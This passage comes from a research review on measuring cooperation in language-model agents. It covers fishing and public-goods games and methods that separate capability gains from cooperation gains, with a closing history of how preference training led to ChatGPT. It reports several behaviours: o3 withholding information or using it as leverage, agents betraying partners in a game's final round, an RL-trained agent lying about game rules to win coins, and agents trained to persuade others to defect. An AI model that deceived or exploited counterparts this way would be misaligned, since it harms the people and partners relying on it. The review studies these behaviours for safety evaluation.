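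The agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12 instead, the 40 tons left in the first month grow to 80, the 20 left in the second grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. They may have done this because they were greedy or because they failed to work out what would happen, and the fish stock alone doesn't show which.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of three scenarios. GPT-4o sustained the resource for 9.3 months on average, GPT-4 for 3.9 and GPT-3.5 for 1.1. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus sustained it for 6.9 months, Sonnet for 1.3 and Haiku for 1.0. No larger or newer model did worse than a smaller or older one in any of the five model families in the main results.

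The study compares survival time with four short tests of skills that the game requires, such as calculating the largest sustainable catch, but gives no correlation with a general capability score. Depending on the test, accuracy accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in survival time. Eight of the 13 models in the main results lasted less than two months on average, so the relation depends heavily on the other five.

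One GovSim experiment suggests that much of the overfishing came from miscalculation. When the researchers told the agents how much they could take in total without shrinking the stock, survival time rose by four months on average. This reminder saved the agents the calculation. It may also have worked as a moral nudge, since the researchers based it on the question "What if everybody does that?" But even a selfish agent gains from preserving the fish stock, so GovSim probably measures foresight more than generosity.

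Recent models still struggle with such problems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in two simulated worlds. In one, agents had to give up some reward to do the cleaning that let apples grow for everyone. In the other, they could ruin an orchard by overpicking. In the orchard, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 did about as badly as a simple program that picks greedily. The study concluded that stronger models "delay these failures rather than avoid them".

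### Reaching a shared goal

When agents share a goal, their scores mostly reflect skill, because none gains by exploiting a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) compared how well models solved mazes alone and with a copy of themselves. Almost all did worse together. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, tended to do better. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but their collaborative results differed drastically.

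*MECoBench* (2026) placed agents in simulated physical environments and found that models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs. But *Compositional RL* (2026) measured how much each model added to a team and found that, among larger models, solo scores did not significantly predict this contribution. Both findings can be right, since correlations usually weaken among models of similar strength.

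The Concordia contest, sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind, used problems in which interests partly conflict, such as haggling over fruit prices or deciding whether to join a strike. It can't show how cooperation changes with model strength, because all 25 teams had to build their agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The teams could change only the software around the model, such as its memory and instructions.

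The contest does show that cooperation scores can differ while the underlying model stays the same. On a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), agents averaged 0.43, and five did significantly better than a baseline agent that the organisers called rational. Persuasion, a dual-use skill, was the main ability that set the best agents apart. A team could therefore raise its cooperation score by making its agent more persuasive, without changing the model's scores on general benchmarks.

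### Contributing when free-riding pays

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to give to a common pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without these powers. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

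The study compared conventional models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The highest contributor, Llama 3.3 70B, gave about as much as the people in the original experiment, who averaged 18.3.

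This is fairly good evidence of a difference, but the sample is small. The reasoning group was three OpenAI models, one of which the researchers ran at three levels of reasoning effort. If reasoning were unrelated to contributions, these three models would still have a 1 in 35 chance of coming last among all seven models, and a 1 in 10 chance among OpenAI's five.

More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Larger contributions also don't always leave a group better off. At high effort, the agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. They punished each other often, and each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

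*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) suggests that such mixed results arise because better reasoning moves a model's behaviour towards the incentives stated in the game. A reasoning model would then defect more when the rules reward defection and cooperate more when they reward cooperation. As support, the paper cites research in which reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models in games where agents help those with a good reputation. If this hypothesis is right, the direction of the correlation between capability and willingness to cooperate depends on the payoffs the researchers chose.

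### Differences between companies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models' willingness to cooperate, covering 25 models from seven companies and 38 games. Scores in coordination games, where players mainly need to make matching choices, ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

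A model's cooperation rate was more closely associated with its developer than with its size, reasoning ability or generation. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the changes.

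Affonso suggests that larger models may cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. But some of that gap could come from the opponents. The small models played against each other as well as against simple programs, while the larger models faced only the programs, with one trial per condition.

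The average rate also doesn't show what models do when they can no longer be punished. In games with a known last round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. An agent has to plan ahead to betray a partner at the right moment, so better planning could make some models less trustworthy while barely changing their average score.

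Affonso doesn't report a correlation with a general capability score. The dataset is public, so a reviewer could calculate one using the models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores, ideally within each company as well as across all 25 models.

### Helping when it costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested cooperation in a setting with no temptation to exploit others. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds, and each had to collect pieces of information from the others to complete its tasks. Sending a piece cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed 204 tasks.

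Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, although the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between this score and general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, was 0.08.

A correlation of 0.08 shows neither that more capable models are less cooperative nor that capability is irrelevant to cooperation. With eight models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.68 to 0.75, so the results are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. It would take about 26 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from zero.

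The most useful part of the study separates skill from willingness. One condition automated all requests, so the agents only had to share what others asked for. Another automated the sharing, so the agents only had to make requests and submit finished tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (willingness) | Sharing automated (skill) |
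|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The three models with the highest skill scores have the three lowest willingness scores. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between skill and willingness is −0.48, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.37, so the relation could be due to chance. The three high-skill models all come from OpenAI, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from the effect of the company.

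Yadav and colleagues also read the models' private reasoning. o3 openly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its entries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3's output nearly tripled. Both results support the view that o3 could help but often chose not to.

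The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests truthfully in the normal game but scored only 17% when the researchers automated the requests. An agent unwilling to share would have ignored requests in both conditions. The automated condition may therefore measure something besides willingness, such as how well a model handles a large number of messages.

### Comparison with the results for ethics

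These are the five main studies, with what each can show about capability:

| Study | Models and sample | What the score mostly reflects | Direction as capability rises | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 15 models, five runs per scenario | Skill | Up | Not reported |
| Smith and colleagues | One model, agents from 25 teams | Skill, including persuasion | Can't be tested | None possible |
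| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Seven models, mostly five runs each | Willingness | Lower for reasoning models, but higher with more effort in one of them | Not reported |
| Affonso | 25 models, over 50,000 games | Willingness | Differs by company | Not reported |
| Yadav and colleagues | Eight models, five runs each | Both | No clear direction | 0.08 (−0.68 to 0.75) |

Skill at cooperation seems to rise with capability, as scores on ETHICS, the test of moral knowledge, did. Willingness to cooperate varies by company, much as Wang and colleagues found for resistance to jailbreaks. It doesn't show the clear decline that Ren and colleagues found for avoiding harm in text adventures or for avoiding flattery.

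None of the five studies gave the same models both a quiz about fair cooperation and a game that rewarded exploitation. Yadav and colleagues come closest, but their agents had nothing to gain by withholding information. The prediction that more capable models know more about cooperation without behaving more cooperatively is therefore plausible but unproven.

### What distorts cooperation scores

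Prompt wording can change a model's cooperation score. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for public goods games. Some prompts used words such as "collective" or "altruistic", and others used words such as "selfish". Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under the first kind of prompt and 8% under the second. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's cooperated 39% and 14% of the time.

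Gemini was the least cooperative of the three models under the collective prompts and the most cooperative under the selfish ones, so a rank correlation between cooperation and capability could change sign with the prompt's wording. *Same Method, Different Task* cites this study as evidence that newer models produce worse societies, but the study's May 2026 workshop version compares only these three models and doesn't rank them by age or capability.

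Other details that shouldn't matter can change the scores. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs for five models. In six of the ten pairs of models, the two cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions as the payoffs changed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game collapsed faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese.

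How much of the game's history a model sees can matter more than any of these. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw only the last round and 25% when it saw the last 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases.

Some differences between models persist when the prompt wording changes. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models divided into egoists and altruists, and that this division was stable across all the prompts tested. Because a team can't know in advance whether its results will be stable, it should test several wordings and report whether the ranking of models holds.

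The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Stronger models probably recognise more games, which could raise or lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how they would treat a real customer.

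*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round of a public goods game. People's contributions usually decline in later rounds, but the models' did not. Letting players punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the researchers could make the comparison. These results fit the explanation that the models had learned how famous experiments begin, though the study doesn't prove that memory is the cause.

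One way to check is to present the same incentives in an unfamiliar story. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did this with two of the models they tested, and each mostly behaved as before, one contributing and the other free-riding. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one game.

Many models copy their partner's last move, so their cooperation scores depend on who they play. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 75% of the time with a partner that cooperates in 80% of rounds, but about 31% of the time with one that cooperates in 30% of rounds. An assessor could therefore mistake a difference in partners for a difference between models.

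In a variant of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into cooperation, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The shared resource lasted 6.6 months on average, compared with 9.3 in the standard game. Models can also respond differently from people to whether their partners stay the same. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing, while the model Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

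A cooperation score can mix skill with willingness to help. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly in the normal game, at 38.6% and 30.5%. GPT-5 mini was highly skilled but shared little, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared willingly but struggled with its own tasks. A developer who made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at planning would raise its score without making it more willing to help, and could advertise the gain as progress on cooperation.

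Counting how often agents cooperate doesn't solve the problem, because more cooperation isn't always better. Willis and colleagues used a game in which four players avoid a disaster if at least two contribute. Each player gains 2 if the group avoids the disaster, and a player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more. The group's total is 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 if exactly two contribute, but 8 if all four do. A model that always contributes would have a perfect cooperation rate but a lower total, and a skilled model might contribute less because it had worked this out.

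### Choosing cooperation projects

Scale will probably improve the skills that cooperation needs, such as foreseeing that a shared resource will collapse, working out what a partner knows and following a joint plan. If a team promises only to raise GovSim survival times by making agents plan better, the reviewer should expect ordinary progress to bring much of the gain anyway. The project would probably also raise general capabilities, since planning is one of them. The *OpenSocialJax* results mean that the gain from ordinary progress could take a long time, but they don't show that a cooperation project would bring it sooner without raising general capabilities.

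Scaling doesn't reliably make models more willing to cooperate. The differences between companies suggest that training choices matter more than size, which is encouraging for a project that aims to change willingness directly. They also mean that a company's models can become less cooperative from one version to the next. A customer who replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing agent would get a more capable model that cooperated about an eighth as often in Affonso's games. A test that catches such drops before release would provide a benefit that scaling wouldn't.

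No study here shows that models reliably become less willing to cooperate as they improve. The strongest warning signs are free-riding by reasoning models and last-round betrayal, which both require an agent to recognise its own advantage. A reviewer could reasonably give extra credit to projects that target these two behaviours.

Whether others will do the research also depends on who benefits from cooperation. Yadav and colleagues improved o3's cooperation with a small bonus, and that of several other models with explicit instructions to ask, share and submit. A company that runs all ten agents for one customer can add such instructions itself. When the agents belong to competing companies, nobody can instruct them all, and each owner may profit from an agent that withholds information. Research on that case needs outside funding more, although cooperation is also hardest to measure there.

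The negotiating team could make its proposal much easier to judge by reporting two scores: how often its agent finds a deal when one exists, and how often it exploits a counterpart's mistake when it would gain by doing so. The team should measure both on at least 26 models from several companies, with more than one wording and type of partner. If only the first score rises with capability, the reviewer would know that the project has to justify its funding on the basis of the second.

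## Experiments that measure capability before and after a cooperation method is applied

By comparing many models, the negotiating team can learn how its scores would change with ordinary progress. To find out how its own training affects capability, the team has to apply that training to one model and measure the model's capability before and after.

In an early experiment on image recognition, Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their ability to detect anomalies, a safety metric. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unusual image as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also detected anomalies better, and a method that raised accuracy improved anomaly detection no more than this trend predicted. But the plot also shows that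 researchers can improve anomaly detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

Capabilities externalities are harder to assess for cooperation methods than for anomaly detection. An anomaly detector can often run alongside a classifier without changing it, but cooperation training usually changes the model itself and may teach it dual-use skills. A test of a cooperation method therefore needs more than two measurements.

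### Three versions of one model

A full before-and-after test uses three versions of the same model. The baseline is the model as it was, the method version has had the cooperation training, and the control has had the same amount of computing power spent on it with other data. The team then scores each version on the target metric, on a set of general benchmarks and on harmful tasks that call for dual-use skills. Suppose the negotiating team gets these made-up results, each out of 100:

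| Version | Finds deals that benefit both sides | General benchmarks | Succeeds in deceiving a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Control | 52 | 73 | 21 |
| Method | 65 | 74 | 30 |

The model trained with the cooperation method finds deals 15 points more often than the baseline. Both started from the same weights, so differences in size or developer can't explain the gain, as they could in a comparison of many models. The control gained 2 points, so the other 13 come from the content of the cooperation training.

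On the general benchmarks, the method version scores 4 points above the baseline but only 1 point above the control. The capabilities externality depends on what would have happened without the project. It is 1 point if the developer would have spent the computing power on ordinary training anyway, and 4 points if the model would have stayed as it was.

The 10-point rise in deception skill in the last column would worry a reviewer most, because extra training of another kind accounts for only 1 of those points.

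The choice of control data affects how large the method's effect on capabilities appears. If a control trained on difficult mathematics gained 6 points on the general benchmarks, the version with the cooperation method would look harmless by comparison, even though it scored 4 points above the baseline. The team should therefore report comparisons with both the baseline and the control, and choose control data similar to what developers ordinarily use.

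The cooperation score needs a control too, because ordinary training changes how models cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three released versions of each of seven model families: the pretrained model, the same model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. In the six games with two choices, seeing the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after the fine-tuning and 11 points after the further training. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on data unrelated to cooperation might therefore lower its cooperation score, and a team that compared a good method only with the pretrained model might underrate the method.

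### Debate and the equal-compute control

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. Earlier work credited debate with significant gains over a single model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether the exchange of answers causes these gains.

The experiment tested 23 small open-weight models from 11 developers on 100 problems per task. In the main version, three agents debated for three rounds, and the majority of their final answers counted. Each debate produces nine answers, so the control took the majority of nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy across the models. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

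| Task | One answer | Debate | Majority of nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Compared with the control, the exchange between agents slightly lowered MMLU scores. Without the control, a reviewer would conclude that debate raises scores by 6.6 points, a large capabilities externality. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the control, because the agents reread each other's answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly reports that debate only slightly beats voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

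Debate makes a model more accurate than answering once. But anyone can get the same improvement by sampling and voting, so a safety project that uses debate adds almost no capability that others don't already have. This conclusion applies to agents that all see the same question. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found debate's clearest benefits where one party knows something the other doesn't, as is usual in a negotiation.

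Their study also shows how a technical fault can distort the comparison. Some debate transcripts grew too long for the software running the models, and it gave no warning. When the researchers corrected this, debate went from 1.8 points behind the control to level with it. A team whose cooperating agents talk at length could make the same mistake and measure a loss of capability when there was actually a gain.

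### Self-play and mathematical reasoning

Training by self-play changes a model's weights, so its effects can carry over to tasks unrelated to the games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a short negotiation game. One model played both sides and learned by reinforcement learning, with the result of each game as the only reward. The training included no benchmark questions. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, with some science and general knowledge.

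They compared self-play with supervised training on 25,000 games played by a stronger model. These are average scores across the eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Supervised training on expert games | Self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
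| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

For the smallest Qwen model, supervised training on games gave 5.7 of the 10.5 points, so about half the gain came from seeing good play. Other controls replaced the copy of itself that the model trained against with a different opponent. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. Training against a fixed model produced smaller gains, which levelled off once the model being trained found ways to exploit its opponent. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and an opponent that keeps improving seems to matter.

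Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the games teach habits of reasoning that also help in mathematics. They had a language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but 28% of solutions. The similar use of case-by-case reasoning fits their explanation, but it may not be what raised the mathematics scores.

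The large gains were all in base models, which had little or no training in following instructions. Such models may not have learned to work through a problem before answering, and many kinds of practice could teach them to. Companies build their agents on models already trained to follow instructions, so the gains of 1.4 and 2.0 points are a better guide for a reviewer than the headline figure of 10.5.

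SPIRAL used only zero-sum games, but *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models on both cooperative and competitive ones. Its models improved on several mathematics benchmarks by about as much as SPIRAL's. In a team of cooperating agents, the model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, did well on many of the benchmarks. So training on cooperative games probably doesn't avoid the capabilities externality, at least when those games demand as much reasoning as competitive ones.

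The SPIRAL paper acknowledges the Cooperative AI Foundation as one of several funders. The paper's stated aim was to improve reasoning, so the gain was not a side effect. But a team could use nearly the same training loop to teach cooperation, and a funder would then have to expect some of the same gain.

### Training a model to cooperate

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came close to running the full design on a cooperation method. In its game, two teams of five agents play ten rounds. Before each round, teammates argue in turn and then vote on whether the team cooperates. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds multiply these payoffs by up to ten, which makes defecting more tempting.

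The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They then placed trained agents in teams of untrained ones, in scenarios not included in training. Teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no trained agents, 62.2% with one, and 95.6% with five.

The control agents were the same model, fine-tuned by the same recipe on 10,607 examples of general reasoning. A team of five of them cooperated 31% of the time, so ordinary fine-tuning can't explain the 95.6%. The headline result for a single agent is less clear, because one control agent also raised cooperation, to 41%. That is a 16-point rise, compared with 37 points for one cooperation-trained agent. Noise may account for much of the control agent's effect, since there were only ten runs per condition and adding more control agents lowered cooperation again.

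Hsing and colleagues then compared the trained model with the original on two general benchmarks. On GSM8K, their scores differed by one question out of 1,319. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each solved 83 of 164. The researchers wanted to show that cooperation training had not damaged the model, but a reviewer can also see from the comparison that it had not made the model much more capable.

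The researchers tested dual-use effects less directly. When trained agents could state their vote but not argue for it, cooperation with one such agent present fell from 62% to 38%, so the method works largely by making the agent more persuasive. To see whether the same method could spread defection, they trained another agent on arguments for defecting. This agent cut cooperation among untrained Llama agents from 62% to 13%. Someone could therefore misuse the method, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cooperative model itself had become better at harmful persuasion. Testing that would require asking the original, control and cooperative models to talk a counterpart into a bad deal.

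Researchers instructed 100 trained agents to exploit others in a simulated world where agents must trade to survive. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents given the same instructions. They apparently stayed cooperative despite the instructions, which is mildly reassuring, although a determined user could try many other prompts or retrain the model.

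In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which adds one term to the usual reinforcement-learning update. The term reinforces actions that help the opponent when the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages them when it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way learn to cooperate and to punish defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 3 points per round and mutual defection 1, agents averaged 2.96 with the term and 1.0 without it. The games and the rest of the training were the same, so the term must have caused the difference.

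The main experiments measure only rewards in games. SPIRAL gives reason to suspect that both sets of agents might have become better at mathematics. Running a mathematics benchmark on each set would have shown whether the cooperative term added to any improvement. This would have taken little compute, since training a single agent for the most demanding game took about 48 hours on one high-end GPU.

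The study also shows why the test should include a harmful task. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, in a game where rock-paper-scissors hands decide how much each player values some coins. The agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which and then claimed the coins, and the larger model accepted. If an agent trained this way were the control, a cooperation method could look honest by comparison while still producing an agent that lies more than the original model. A reviewer again needs to compare the method with both the control and the original model.

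### How large a change the test can miss

"No measurable effect" can mean that a method left capability alone or that the test was too small to detect a change. Suppose a team gives one set of 1,000 questions to the baseline and another set of 1,000 to the method version, and both have a true accuracy of about 70%. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0205

or about 2.05 percentage points. An observed difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.0 points. If the method really raised accuracy by 4 points, the test would miss it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the change would have to be about 5.7 points.

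Giving both versions the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because only the questions on which they differ matter. If *b* is the number that only the baseline gets right, *c* the number that only the method version gets right and *n* the total, the difference in accuracy is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n* when *b* and *c* are similar. Suppose the two versions differ on 10% of the questions:

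| Questions | Same questions for both? | Smallest significant difference | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | Yes | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | No | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

In Hsing and colleagues' study, the two models had identical HumanEval totals but differed on 26 problems, with each model solving 13 that the other failed. The standard error of the difference is √26/164, or 3.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6. The paper doesn't report how many GSM8K answers changed, but if the share was the same as on HumanEval, the margin would be about 2 points either way. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the training had little effect on school mathematics, but weak evidence about programming.

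The training may not have caused all 26 differences, because a model that picks its words partly at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running the original model twice would show how often that happens.

Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't remove variation between training runs. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs ended in greedy play, although only the random starting conditions differed. A team that trained once would have had a one in four chance of seeing its method fail, and the effect on general benchmarks could also vary between runs. Using many benchmarks increases the risk of a false positive. With eight independent benchmarks and no real effect, there is a 34% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5% level.

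Undetected capability changes matter most for projects with modest safety gains. If λ is 2, an undetected capability gain of 4 points cancels 8 points of safety. A funder could ask applicants to state in advance the largest capability gain they consider acceptable, such as 2 points, and to show afterwards that the whole 95% interval lies below it. Finding no significant difference would then not be enough to pass.

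### Effects outside the experiment

Even a large, careful test measures only the models in it. The gain from self-play varied from 1.4 to 10.5 points across five models of between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these results can't be used to predict its effect on a model a hundred times larger. The cooperation method might not work on the larger model at all. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings to apply Advantage Alignment to Olmo3 7B, another model of similar size to the five, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

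Larger models are difficult to test because they already score near the maximum on many standard benchmarks, which is partly why Ferreira and colleagues chose small models. A team can partly address this by using harder benchmarks and testing several model sizes to see whether the capability gain grows. If the gain rises from 0 to 1 to 3 points as the model gets larger, the result for the smallest model should not reassure a reviewer.

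Other groups may also use the method for purposes the team never tested, as companies have done with earlier safety methods. To check for this, the team could use its method to train a fourth version of the model with the explicit aim of raising general capability, and compare it with a model trained by the best standard method. This would be a fairer test of whether the method can be used to increase capabilities, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure. It would not cover every use that someone else might think of.

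Other teams can use some of a paper's contributions without its code. SPIRAL's training was unstable until the researchers measured each reward against a running average for that game and that player's role. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning before they moved. Another team could implement the correction in an afternoon, and the broader finding, that practice at simple games can improve a model's mathematics, can be passed on in a sentence. SPIRAL proposed extending the work to cooperative games, and MARSHAL reported results on such games about four months later. We can't tell how much SPIRAL influenced MARSHAL, but testing SPIRAL's own models would not have measured that influence.

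## What became of earlier safety research

Tests that a team runs on its own models before publishing can miss a method's largest effects on capability, which may come years later, when other groups adapt it. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

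Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks whose goals are hard to write down as a score, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to earn as much predicted reward as possible. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *u*₁ and *u*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

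e^(*u*₁) / (e^(*u*₁) + e^(*u*₂))

A clip worth one unit more than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of feedback.

The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave two reasons for the project. They worried about AI systems whose objectives don't match people's values. They also expected that a way to train agents on vaguely defined goals would greatly expand what deep reinforcement learning could do.

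Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Its summaries were less impressive because it mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

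*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that people preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained on example summaries. The researchers said their main motive was to align AI systems with their designers' intentions, but they also called the techniques generic and listed dialogue as a possible application. They warned that others could use human feedback to train manipulative models and that automation could put many people out of work. Their discussion of broader impacts didn't mention faster AI progress as a downside.

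OpenAI's alignment team then trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At the end of November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in a similar way. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

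### What the 2022 criteria would have shown

An assessor using the X-Risk Sheet would probably have flagged the 2017 project. Question 10 asks how the work might hasten general capabilities, and the team could have answered it from the opening of its paper. Question 11 deserves a tick because the experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, both standard tests in capabilities research, and so does Question 12, because the agents learned sequential decision making.

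This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the case had helped to shape the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika published their criteria three months after the InstructGPT paper and listed training on user preferences as a source of externalities. The sheet also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a 2017 team with a new Atari method that nobody used again would have ticked the same boxes.

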